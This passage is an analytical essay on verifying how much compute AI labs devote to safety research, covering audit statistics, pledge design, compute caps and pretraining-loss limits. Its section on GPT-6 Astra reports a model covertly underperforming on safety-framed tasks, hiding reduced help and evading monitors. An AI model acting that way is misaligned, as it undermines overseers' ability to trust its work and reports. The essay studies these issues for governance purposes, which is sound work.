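Another approach is to measure the effect on capabilities instead of judging it. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues tried this with benchmarks used to track progress in safety. They combined many language models' scores on ordinary capability tests into one general score for each model, then checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Several correlated closely, including a well-known test of truthfulness and one of moral judgment, while tests of social bias mostly didn't. A company could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher truthfulness score as progress in safety, which the paper calls safetywashing.

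A correlation across models doesn't show whether a particular job is safety or capability work, though. More capable models may be more truthful because they know more, and research that made a model more truthful without teaching it anything new would still be valuable. A more direct test would be to train a model with and without a safety technique and compare the results on capability benchmarks. That would use a lot of compute for each technique, and the company would have to decide whether to count that compute as safety research.

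Accounting standards could at least make different companies' figures comparable. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, by Casper, Bailey and Schreier, addresses a related accounting problem in laws that apply only to models above a certain development cost or amount of compute. It proposes seven principles meant to make gaming harder, avoid discouraging responsible risk reduction, and let companies and jurisdictions apply the rules consistently. The purpose rule is easy to game, and the effect rule may discourage some of the most valuable safety research. Neither will produce consistent figures until someone writes down how to classify instruction training, monitoring and other borderline cases.

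Threshold laws and safety pledges create some of the same incentives. Under a threshold law, a company wants its total to look small, so if safety work doesn't count toward the total, it will want to label as much work as possible as safety work. A company with a pledge to keep will want to do the same. One set of definitions could therefore serve both the law and the pledge, and regulators who closed a loophole for one would tend to close it for the other.

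### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in the week of July 13 to 20. It published the estimate in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic counted alignment, interpretability and evaluations as safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

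Anthropic also gave a figure of 12 percent, but news reports differ on what it measures. Infobae, Soni and Business Today describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research done by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports it as AI-driven research's share of all research compute. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives a range of 6 to 12 percent for "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research.

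The first reading is very probably right. It appears in three reports, and Ghaffary's range makes sense only if both numbers are safety shares. However, Anthropic counted more than the word "monitoring" covers.

On that reading, the two figures together reveal something about the rest of Anthropic's research. Let a be the fraction of research compute that AI-driven work used, and h the safety share of everything else. Then

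6 = 12a + h(1 − a).

Safety's share of the remaining research, h, can't be negative, so AI-driven work used at most half of the research compute. If it used a quarter, h was 4 percent, a third of safety's share of the AI-driven work. Perhaps Anthropic's safety researchers hand more of their work to agents, or perhaps the huge training runs that people direct use so much of the remaining compute that safety's share of it is small. The published figures are compatible with both explanations.

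Soni reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work if that compute advanced safety and capability equally. This is a third rule, between sorting work by its purpose and sorting it by its effect. Under it, a project that helps safety slightly more than it helps capability can presumably still count as safety, whereas Dean and Larsen would count it as capability. By their strictest wording, Anthropic's share would be 6 percent or less, so the figure is conservative only compared with a more generous rule. Anthropic's rule also requires someone to decide whether a project helps safety more than it helps capability, and neither has a unit of measurement.

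Anthropic also pointed out that companies have no standard method for this kind of measurement, and Business Today notes the risk of using AI systems to evaluate work that AI systems produced. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if companies coordinate to slow down, which is a good reason not to use one week in July as the baseline for a promise.

### Chips, people and output

Anthropic cautions that some safety research needs people more than chips. A small team might spend months working out how an AI system could deceive its overseers and then need only a few GPU-hours to test the idea. Infobae also reports that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. A low share of compute is therefore weak evidence that a company neglects safety.

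In April 2026 Anthropic described how nine Claude agents had run a safety research project from start to finish, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings. In 800 cumulative hours, the agents closed 97 percent of the performance gap the task measured, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If agents can do work like this, a shortage of researchers is a weaker excuse for doing little safety research.

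But the whole project cost only about $18,000 in compute. At $3 an hour, that would rent one H100 for 6,000 hours, and a million H100s would complete those hours in about 22 seconds. Anthropic could run many such projects without noticeably changing its safety share. However, this project was a single task with a clear score, and much safety research has no score.

Extra compute also achieves less if nobody has good ideas for using it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

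L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labor, human or AI, and C is research compute. If safety research followed the same equation, and a company raised its safety compute from 6 to 20 units without adding any labor, its progress would increase by only 72 percent, although its compute had more than tripled. The exponents come from a model of AI progress in general, and safety research may respond to compute quite differently.

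For these reasons, it would help if companies published other measures alongside compute. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes several, including how researchers spend their time, partly to find out whether automation speeds up capability research more than safety research. A company could keep safety at a steady 6 percent of compute while its agents became much better at capability work and hardly any better at safety work.

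OpenAI reported something similar in its own model on November 4, 2026. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when they were presented as safety research, and about 16 percent when the same tasks were presented as capability research. Staff had first noticed the problem in August. One researcher who was using Astra to study sabotage by AI models made no progress for days, then progressed quickly after switching to another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a detailed Chinese account of the study.

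To test this, OpenAI built pairs of codebases that had the same technical content and differed only in their variable and function names, comments and documentation. The gap of 6 percentage points shrank only to 5 when researchers excluded runs in which the model openly refused, and to 4.7 when they also excluded runs in which its written reasoning showed an intention to hide that it was helping less. When they excluded every run whose reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt, the gap fell to 0.75 points. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by 50 percent. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation and found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, though it can't rule out motives that the reasoning didn't show.

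An auditor who checked only GPU-hours would have missed Astra's underperformance. If Astra used equal compute under both descriptions, which the published scores don't establish, each GPU-hour of safety work produced five-eighths as much as one of capability work. Safety research with 6 percent of the compute would then produce about what 4 percent should. Even if the company had classified every job correctly, it could have overestimated how much safety research it was doing. OpenAI's monitors mostly didn't flag the behavior either, according to the company's report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

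That ratio is not a reliable estimate for all safety research, because the tasks were hard enough that Astra left most items undone under both descriptions, and some safety research looks more suspicious than the rest. IT之家 reports that Astra withheld a repair from an experiment that trained models to evade monitoring. A cautious model might reasonably have declined to help with that experiment, provided it said so. OpenAI also searched its records of everyday use and found that Astra's reasoning showed an explicit decision to help less without telling the user in 0.25 percent of safety tasks and 0.11 percent of capability tasks. The true rates could be much higher, because most of the underperformance in the coding tests came with no such explicit decision.

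OpenAI found almost no gap in Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the result doesn't hold for every model. OpenAI also didn't test Anthropic's Claude. Still, Anthropic's safety share was highest in research that AI carried out, where an auditor would most need to check that the agents were really doing the work.

### Sorting the same log twice

The best way to find out whether outsiders can tell safety research from capability research would be to have two groups sort the same jobs independently. Anthropic could arrange this fairly soon, because it wants its embedded evaluators to monitor metrics like its compute shares. Two organizations could each label one week's log of jobs by the same written rule, without seeing the company's labels or each other's.

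Two groups labeling the same compute would have to compare their labels job by job, because their totals could match by luck. Even then, high overall agreement can hide disagreement about safety. Suppose each group labels 6 percent of the compute as safety, and the two agree on 95 percent of all compute. The other 5 percent is split evenly between compute that only the first group called safety and compute that only the second did, so they agree on just 3.5 of the 6 percentage points that each labeled safety.

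Statisticians allow for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement, p, with the agreement expected by chance, e:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

Two groups that each labeled 6 percent of the compute as safety at random would agree on 0.06² + 0.94², or 88.7 percent of it. Observed agreement of 95 percent then gives a kappa of about 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If trained evaluators with full access to the code and staff couldn't do much better than that, a pledge to spend 6 percent on safety would mean little, even if the hours were counted accurately. If their kappa reached 0.9, the skeptics' complaint about labels would mostly fail, at least for companies that cooperate.

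Cooperation matters because a company could learn what the evaluators look for. OpenAI researchers made the same task look like either safety or capability research by changing only names, comments and documentation, and a company could disguise capability work in the same way. Pairs like these would make a good test if evaluators added them to the log and checked whether a classifier gave both versions the same label. If the labels differed, the classifier would be relying on the company's descriptions rather than the work. If the classifier were an AI model, the pairs would also show whether it sorted jobs less carefully when they looked like safety research.

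Evaluators could agree with each other and still misjudge capability benefits that take time to appear, as they would have with induction heads. They could return to the log a year later, trace which safety projects had contributed to new models, and ask the staff which ideas they had borrowed. The company would then publish a corrected share for the original period, as statistical agencies do when they revise estimates of economic growth. Comparing a few years of first estimates with their corrections would show how much of the compute first labeled as safety typically turns out to have improved capabilities as well.

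## How accurate a check has to be

Even good evaluators will put some jobs in the wrong category, and a company may keep others out of its log, so no audit of a compute pledge will be exact. An inexact audit can still be worth having, but how inexact it can be depends on what the company stands to gain by cheating, what it would lose if caught, and how big a share it promised.

### What it takes to deter a cheat

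Let G be the gain from secretly diverting compute, q the chance that someone discovers it, and L the loss that follows discovery. A lab that diverts gets G for certain and loses L with probability q, so it does better to keep its promise if

qL > G.

If the gain is 10 and the chance of discovery is 5 percent, the loss has to exceed 10/0.05, or 200. If a better audit raises the chance to 50 percent, the loss only has to exceed 20.

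Repeated audits improve the odds of discovering secret work. If a lab reported every two weeks and each report carried a 5 percent chance of discovery, the chance of exposure within a year would be 74 percent. But that assumes each report gives the auditor an independent chance of finding the work. If the work runs in a building the auditor doesn't know about, 26 reports may be no more likely to expose it than one.

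If a company would gain $4.5 billion a year by breaking its promise, which is what renting a tenth of OpenAI's estimated fleet would cost, and has a 5 percent chance of being caught, then the loss from being caught has to exceed $90 billion to deter it. California's maximum fine of $1 million is far too small. But a large company can face a loss of that size. $90 billion is about 8 percent of what investors thought Anthropic was worth when it listed, and a government could impose a good part of it if it wanted to. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that with harsh enough penalties, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough to verify how companies use their compute, though it describes auditors with deep access as preferable.

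A company worth $1.1 trillion can lose at most that much, so if the chance of being caught is 5 percent, no financial penalty can deter it from cheating when it expects to gain more than $55 billion. A lab that expects to build superintelligence first may well be hoping for more than that.

A state can have much less to lose from being caught, because no court can fine it and its rival's obvious response is to stop cooperating too. In the prisoner's dilemma between labs, each side got 3 a quarter while both kept their promises and 1 once both diverted. If two states play the same game, a state caught diverting loses 2 in every later quarter. If it values each quarter at 0.8 of the one before, those losses add up to 8 today. Diverting for a quarter gains it only 1, so a 12.5 percent chance of being caught is just enough to deter it. But if diverting gained it 10, even the certainty of being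 caught wouldn't deter it, because it would lose only 8.

States could try to increase what a cheat stands to lose. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China under which AI chips would eventually carry software that lets either country halt them at any time. A cheat could then lose the use of its chips as well as its rival's cooperation. States can also keep refused inspections from lowering q. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear nonproliferation.

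### What 30 projects can reveal

Dean and Larsen would sample about 30 non-capability projects for each report, in proportion to their compute. Let m be the fraction of that compute which is really capability work, and r the chance that the auditor recognizes a mislabeled project after drawing it. The chance of exposing at least one is

1 − (1 − mr)³⁰.

| Mislabeled compute | Auditor recognizes all | Auditor recognizes half | Auditor recognizes a tenth |
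|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 45% | 26% | 6% |
| 5% | 79% | 53% | 14% |
| 10% | 96% | 79% | 26% |

Halving an auditor's ability to recognize cheating reduces the chance of catching it exactly as much as halving the amount of cheating. Cankaya's design for checks between states relies on a similar argument, that random sampling takes little effort because it has to catch only one instance. A commenter on the forum version of Cankaya's overview doubted that this holds when inspectors have to judge whether a job is allowed, rather than check it against a fixed limit or a list of approved models. That doubt applies fully to safety research.

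A small sample with no mislabeling is only weak evidence that a company labels its projects correctly. If an auditor who recognizes all mislabeling finds none in 30 projects, it can be 95 percent confident only that the mislabeling rate is below about 9.5 percent. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 clean projects. But if the same auditor checked 30 projects per report, a company that mislabeled 2 percent in every report would have a 97 percent chance of being caught within six reports.

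These are percentages of the non-capability projects, which use only 4 percent of all compute in Dean and Larsen's imaginary company. Mislabeling a tenth of that would free 0.4 percent of the company's compute, which hardly seems worth the risk. A company that wanted to divert more would hide the work in a larger category. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that has slowed down, serving customers takes 51 percent of compute, so hiding work in a tenth of that would free about 5 percent of the total. AI Futures Project worries about a version of this, in which an outside firm poses as an ordinary customer, has the model generate training data, and sends the data back. The 30 draws would miss this, so the auditor would need separate samples of customer traffic and of chips reported as idle.

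### Six points of error

Dean and Larsen's summary of their case for stricter auditing gives no unit for the error of "~6%" that they hope to achieve. If they mean 6 percent of whatever figure the company reports, a reported 20 percent could really be 21.2, and a reported 5 percent would be accurate to within a third of a point. If they mean 6 percentage points of the company's total compute, which is the more cautious reading, the result depends on the promise:

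| Audited share | Possible true share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0 to 11% |
| 20% | 14 to 26% |
| 25% | 19 to 31% |
| 66% | 60 to 72% |

An auditor with this much error couldn't distinguish a company that gives safety 5 percent of its compute from one that gives it nothing. But it could easily distinguish a company that had capped capability work at 20 percent from the imaginary company, which has no cap and spends 66 percent. A violation could still be serious, since 26 percent is nearly a third more than the cap allows, but it would be far below the imaginary company's 66 percent.

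Dean and Larsen's two examples show the difference within a single company. When the company slows down, its capability share falls by 46 points, while non-capability research rises from 4 to 11 percent of compute. That 7-point rise is barely larger than the error. The audit could show that the company had slowed down and still leave real doubt about whether it was doing much more safety research.

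Caps don't always have the advantage, though. AI Futures Project has proposed requiring companies to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability work. A company that hid another six percentage points of capability work would more than double that share.

The same proposal would enforce a safety floor without requiring such precise judgments about what compute was used for. The government would start with a floor of about 5 percent of compute, low enough to be tolerable even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would have to publish the results of the work done with that compute and nearly all the code. A company that used it for capability research would therefore bear the whole cost but share the benefits with its competitors. The auditor would mainly check that the work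 had been published, which is much easier than deciding what it was for. The government could raise the floor to 25 percent once the arrangement seemed to work. But companies may keep their best code out of anything they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real models.

### What hidden compute is worth

Six percent of a fleet of 1.7 million H100-equivalents is 102,000, about as many as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2023. A rival would find that alarming, but extra compute has diminishing returns. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so a lab that gives up a large share loses less ground than one might expect. For the same reason, a lab that secretly keeps some of that share also gains less than one might expect.

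Tadepalli's model of software progress, in which progress rises with the 0.45 power of research compute, gives a rough estimate of how much a lab could gain by cheating. With the same staff, a lab using 26 percent of its compute for capability research would progress about 13 percent faster than one using 20 percent. A lab using 66 percent would progress about 71 percent faster. The audit would therefore cut the maximum gain from cheating from 71 percent to 13 percent, which is about six weeks of extra progress a year.

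Whether six weeks matters depends on how far apart the labs are. ChinaTalk puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones, so a Chinese lab that cheated at this rate would need years to catch up through cheating alone. If two American labs are nearly level, six weeks could decide which one automates its own research first. A lab that thinks the race is about reaching that point first won't be satisfied with a check that has a 6-point error.

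### False alarms

An honest lab sometimes fails a check too. If an honest lab faces a chance f of wrongful punishment, keeping its promise no longer protects it completely, and the condition becomes

(q − f)L > G.

In the case with a gain of 10 and a 5 percent chance of discovery, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent raises the required loss from 200 to 250, and a rate of 4 percent raises it to 1,000. At 5 percent no penalty works, because the lab is as likely to be penalized if it keeps its promise as if it breaks it.

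False alarms also make true ones less informative. Suppose one lab in ten cheats, and a check flags 80 percent of cheating labs and 5 percent of honest ones. Out of 100 labs, it would flag 8 that cheat and 4 or 5 that don't, so more than a third of the flagged labs would be honest. If labs reported every two weeks and the check's errors were independent, about three quarters of honest labs would be falsely flagged at least once a year.

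A wrong accusation between states could be dangerous in itself. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, cites the overconfident assessment of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical signs. It recommends an investigation in which the accused discloses more at each stage until the investigators can attribute the signs to either a technical fault or malice.

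Investigating in stages can greatly reduce wrong accusations. Suppose a closer look clears nine in ten of the honest labs that the check flagged and confirms nine in ten of the cheats it flagged. Wrong accusations then fall from over a third of all accusations to about 6 percent, while the two stages together still catch 72 percent of cheats. A cheap monitor that is fairly prone to false alarms, like Kimpson's probe on a chip's power cable, could be useful as a first stage, as long as nobody punishes a lab based on its readings alone.

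### Partial trust or false comfort

Supporters of early audits expect trust to grow with practice. Dean and Larsen hope that if a company's figures are verified, competitors will believe it when it says it is slowing down, and that this could start a "race to the top". They also argue that a government can write a workable law faster if companies have already built and stress-tested the audit process.

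*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), by a self-described non-expert, makes a related point about treaties. Because the technical tools aren't ready, governments that agreed now to pause training would probably have to switch off their data centers and enforce the pause with inspectors and satellites. With better tools, they could let the data centers reopen, which would make the pause less burdensome.

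The opposite worry is that companies will cite an audit that changes nothing. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). A paper she co-wrote also warns that companies may capture the people who assess them. This could happen through funding. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in used $400,000 worth of AI processing, on credits that OpenAI paid for. California plans to certify independent verifiers, but not until 2028.

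The companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the announced milestones concerns compute shares, so by January 2027 a company could truthfully call itself externally audited even if no one had checked how much of its compute goes to safety.

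Both sides have a point, and much of their disagreement is about what share of cheats an audit would catch, which nobody has measured. In the stag hunt, a lab should cooperate only if it is more than 50 percent sure its rival is honest. Suppose it starts at 40 percent, and the rival then passes an audit that honest labs always pass. If the audit catches 80 percent of cheats, the lab's confidence should rise to 77 percent, enough to cooperate. If it catches only 20 percent, confidence should rise to 45 percent, and the lab should still refuse. An audit gives false comfort when the lab treats a weak one as strong, which is easy to do when no auditor can say which kind it has performed.

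Trials could estimate an audit's detection rate. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programs and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. A company could have a small team plant deceptions in its records while the auditors work as usual, and pay the team a bonus for each one the auditors miss. If the team planted 30 and the auditors found 24, the true detection rate would probably lie between 61 and 92 percent, which is precise enough to distinguish the strong audit from the weak one. The false-alarm rate needs a separate test, using honest reports. If the auditors checked 60 of them, about six months of reports from five companies, and made no wrongful accusations, that would suggest a rate below 5 percent.

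The team should try several kinds of cheating: mislabeling capability research, running jobs outside the log, routing work through a customer's account, and breaking a large job into innocent-looking pieces. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, think cloud providers could probably detect the last of these. The auditors should then publish a separate detection rate for each method, because an average would be misleading. If they caught 95 percent of mislabeled jobs and 5 percent of jobs outside the log, the average would be 50 percent, but a company that meant to cheat would keep its jobs out of the log. Its chance of being caught would then be 5 percent, and deterring it from a gain of 10 would again take a loss of more than 200.

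## Whether a fixed share is the right thing to promise

Even if auditors could measure safety's share of compute perfectly, a fixed share might be the wrong thing to promise. A company could keep the promise by moving chips from serving customers to safety research, without slowing its development of stronger models. It could also give safety researchers most of their chips too late to do much good. A rival who mainly fears the company's speed might prefer a promise about capability research, or about the models that come out of it.

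### A model of one lab's compute

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan asks how a lab should divide its compute to make catastrophe least likely. Gan models a lab that starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. The model covers takeoff, the period that begins when AI can automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts. Takeoff lasts 18 months if the lab keeps its starting shares, and the lab's compute doubles every six months.

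Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 over the period at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × √(xK),

where K is the lab's total compute, x is the share going to capability research, and φ(F) is how productive research is with a model of capability F. Gan has φ rise tenfold, because better models do research faster. The square root means that halving x slows research by 29 percent rather than by half. A lab that halved its research share throughout would finish 4.1 months late.

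Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which grows each month by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/0.05)),

where s is safety's share of compute. The first ½ is learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a lab picks up by studying models already in use. Doubling s from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only a fifth.

Catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its monthly risk is

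[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

The first term, h, is the danger of having a model that capable for another month. The second is the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far the lab advances capability, not how fast. A slower lab is exposed to the first danger for longer, but its safety researchers also have more time to learn before each new level. After 18 months, what they have learned cuts the risk to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be if the safety share is 5 percent, and to about an eighth if it is 15 percent.

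In Gan's model, a regulator chooses the shares under two limits. No capability milestone may arrive more than 12 months late, because a rival might catch up, and customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Gan assumes that the regulator can observe and enforce the split, and so compares promises that everyone already believes.

### Who should give up the chips

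In Gan's main comparison, taking a chip from capability research reduces risk by 25 percent more than taking one from customers, because it also gives safety researchers more time. But it delays the end of the takeoff period, when the lab no longer needs its research chips and can use them to serve customers. If customers could use all those chips right away, they would lose a lot from the delay, and it would be better to take the safety compute from them now. If they couldn't use any, some of the safety compute should come from capability research too. The better choice switches when customers' share after takeoff is 63.5 percent.

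Where the compute for safety should come from also depends on assumptions that are hard to check. Gan values customer services by the square root of their quantity. If the benefit of extra services falls much faster than that, the compute should come from capability research in both cases, and if it falls more slowly, from customer services. It should also come from capability research if that research starts with more than 64 percent of the compute. Gan takes Anthropic's accounts as evidence that it does, since at most 27 percent of the company's compute spending went to paying customers. But the rest includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

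A pledge that names only the safety share of compute lets the company choose which other work gets less, and a rival hoping for a slowdown gets one only if the company takes the compute from capability research.

### Why early chips are worth more

The timing of safety compute matters a good deal in Gan's results. The three larger safety programs below take all their extra compute from customers. Each reduces customers' services by the same 11.5 percent, and none delays the lab. The dates come from Gan's formula for when the lab reaches each level of capability.

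| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for 12 months, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by month 15 | 51.0% |

Knowledge reduces risk in all the months after it is gained, so knowledge gained in the last month reduces hardly any. The lab also gives up less by diverting chips from customers early, because its models are weaker then and a given share of its compute is a smaller amount.

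The fall from 75 to 51 percent comes from an assumed scenario. Gan again took the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's example, and he set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance to 40 percent. Nobody has measured either number. If the chance at full speed is 25 percent instead, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

People should be cautious about the early-spending plans because the lab would cut safety to 5 percent of compute just before the most dangerous period. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in the second half of capability development, which at full speed takes only the last three months. Cutting safety then makes sense only if lessons from weaker models still apply to much stronger ones, as they do in Gan's main version. Spending later could also be better if safety research became more than about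 three times as productive during takeoff. That might well happen if AI systems take over the research, as OpenAI hoped when it made its pledge.

Still, the result is a reason not to deliver the compute late. On one reading of OpenAI's 20 percent promise, most of the compute would arrive in the fourth year. A company that followed that schedule could satisfy an auditor even though it had missed most of the period in which the research would have helped.

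### What a constant share costs

A company has to choose its promised share before it knows how well safety research will work. Gan tests how much this matters by having the regulator commit to constant shares without knowing which of 13 versions of safety research is true. The versions differ, for example, in how productive the research is and whether its lessons carry over to stronger models. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the regulator does at most 0.15 percentage points worse than one who knew which version was true.

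The other three have spillover, meaning that safety work also makes models more able. If customers can use all the freed chips, a regulator who doesn't know about spillover can lose 5.9 points. Safety work that also speeds up capability causes less delay and takes less from customers, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could have set a larger safety share. Companies and auditors would therefore gain more from finding out which safety projects improve capabilities than from estimating exactly how productive safety research is.

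These comparisons are between constant shares, so they show that ignorance does little harm but don't measure the harm from keeping the share constant. Keeping safety at 14.8 percent throughout leaves the chance of catastrophe 6.7 points higher than under the best plan that starts high and falls. The risk can also be high even when ignorance adds little to it. In one version, the danger continues after the takeoff period, and the constant share that Gan's regulator chooses leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

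### Capping capability research

A rival worried about speed would learn more from a limit on capability research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would add a year's delay to the intelligence explosion, a period of rapid progress driven by AI improving itself. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that time to put something more durable in place.

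Gan's equation gives a delay of the same order. Suppose a lab with 66 percent of its compute in capability work, like Dean and Larsen's imaginary company, would finish the takeoff period in 18 months. Cutting that share to 15 percent would delay it by about nine months.

A cap set as a percentage of compute allows more capability work as the fleet grows. If a company's compute quadruples every year, 15 percent of next year's fleet equals 60 percent of this year's. A company that cut capability work from 66 to 15 percent would be back to its old amount of capability compute in about 13 months. It would still have far less than it would have had without the cap, but holding capability compute steady would require capping GPU-hours or continually lowering the percentage.

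Auditors would check a cap on compute for capability research much as they would check a floor on compute for safety, and a company could cheat on either by hiding chips or mislabeling jobs. But a company could also meet the floor with pointless work, such as running the same safety test ten thousand times. That work would not help it stay under the cap unless it displaced capability research.

Under the cap, the company still has the chips and could return them to capability research as soon as the promise ended or the company decided to break it. Researchers call this a compute overhang. The cap also doesn't guarantee any safety research, since a company could use all the freed compute to serve customers.

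### Promising to act at a threshold

IFP's proposal to move resources out of the riskiest automated research is a conditional promise that takes effect only past a set threshold. Such a rule could be acceptable both to people who expect AI to transform its own development and to people who doubt it, because it would move no resources if the doubters were right. IFP thinks AI could still advance much faster than it does today under this kind of pacing. A fixed share, by contrast, takes chips from other uses even if the danger never appears.

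IFP hasn't said where the thresholds should be, and somebody would have to measure when a company crossed one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Anthropic gave a similar difficulty as a reason for dropping its promise to pause.

Suppose the rule took effect once AI had doubled the speed of a company's progress. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a speedup of about two times, was so uncertain that well-informed people could have placed the company above or below that threshold. A company close to the threshold would have an incentive to choose the lower estimate, test its models less thoroughly, or postpone the test until it had finished the research.

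AI Futures Project would combine the two approaches by having the government adjust the minimum shares for customers and safety research as it measured how capable the leading models were. Companies would always have to set aside some compute, so a late or doubtful measurement would do less damage. But they would have a reason to make their models look less capable than they were, and a rival could no longer tell from the original promise how much compute a company had to set aside that year.

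The same group has proposed letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Anthropic will wait only 14 days before using each new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company also moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the run begin, and that the company decides for itself which work is exempt as safety research. An auditor could check the wait from logs that record which model did each job, but would need evidence of the old plan to check the postponement.

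### A ceiling on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to limit the models themselves. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, he proposed common limits based on pretraining loss "and other measurements". Companies would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example by developing a monitoring method to replace reading a model's written reasoning.

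Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the correct token. Pretraining loss is the average over many tokens the model hasn't seen before, and lower is better. On a test set of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, which means it typically gave the right token a probability of 37 percent. GPT-4 reached 0.91. OpenAI's models started producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, or a typical probability of 47 percent.

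Pachocki uses loss mainly because he expects further major abilities to appear between a loss of 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know which ones. A test of hacking or biology can detect only a danger somebody thought to test for, and most tests soon become too easy for models. A company can also measure loss before the later stages of training bring out a model's abilities. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

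Companies would have to agree on a shared test set, because they now use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could build one fairly easily, but they worry more about cheating (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). A company could train an excellent model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z zero probability, so its loss would be infinite.

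An auditor would notice that, but might miss a subtler change. Suppose a company mixed a little random noise into its model's predictions, so that each correct token got 95 percent of its former probability. The model would still rank the likely tokens in the same order, but its loss would rise by about 0.05. That is enough to make a model with a loss of 0.68 look like one at 0.73, on the other side of Pachocki's danger zone. Larsen and colleagues would have auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to see whether its predictions improve.

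A ceiling on loss also creates an overhang, but of ideas rather than chips. Researchers could keep discovering better training methods without using them in a large run. If someone stole the methods or the company broke its promise, capability could jump. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because it would slow development and companies could improve the standard later. However, they think other ways of pacing would work better.

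### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and praised OpenAI for sharing its data, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and receive rewards for success. A detailed Chinese report on the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives his figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

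| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi writes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

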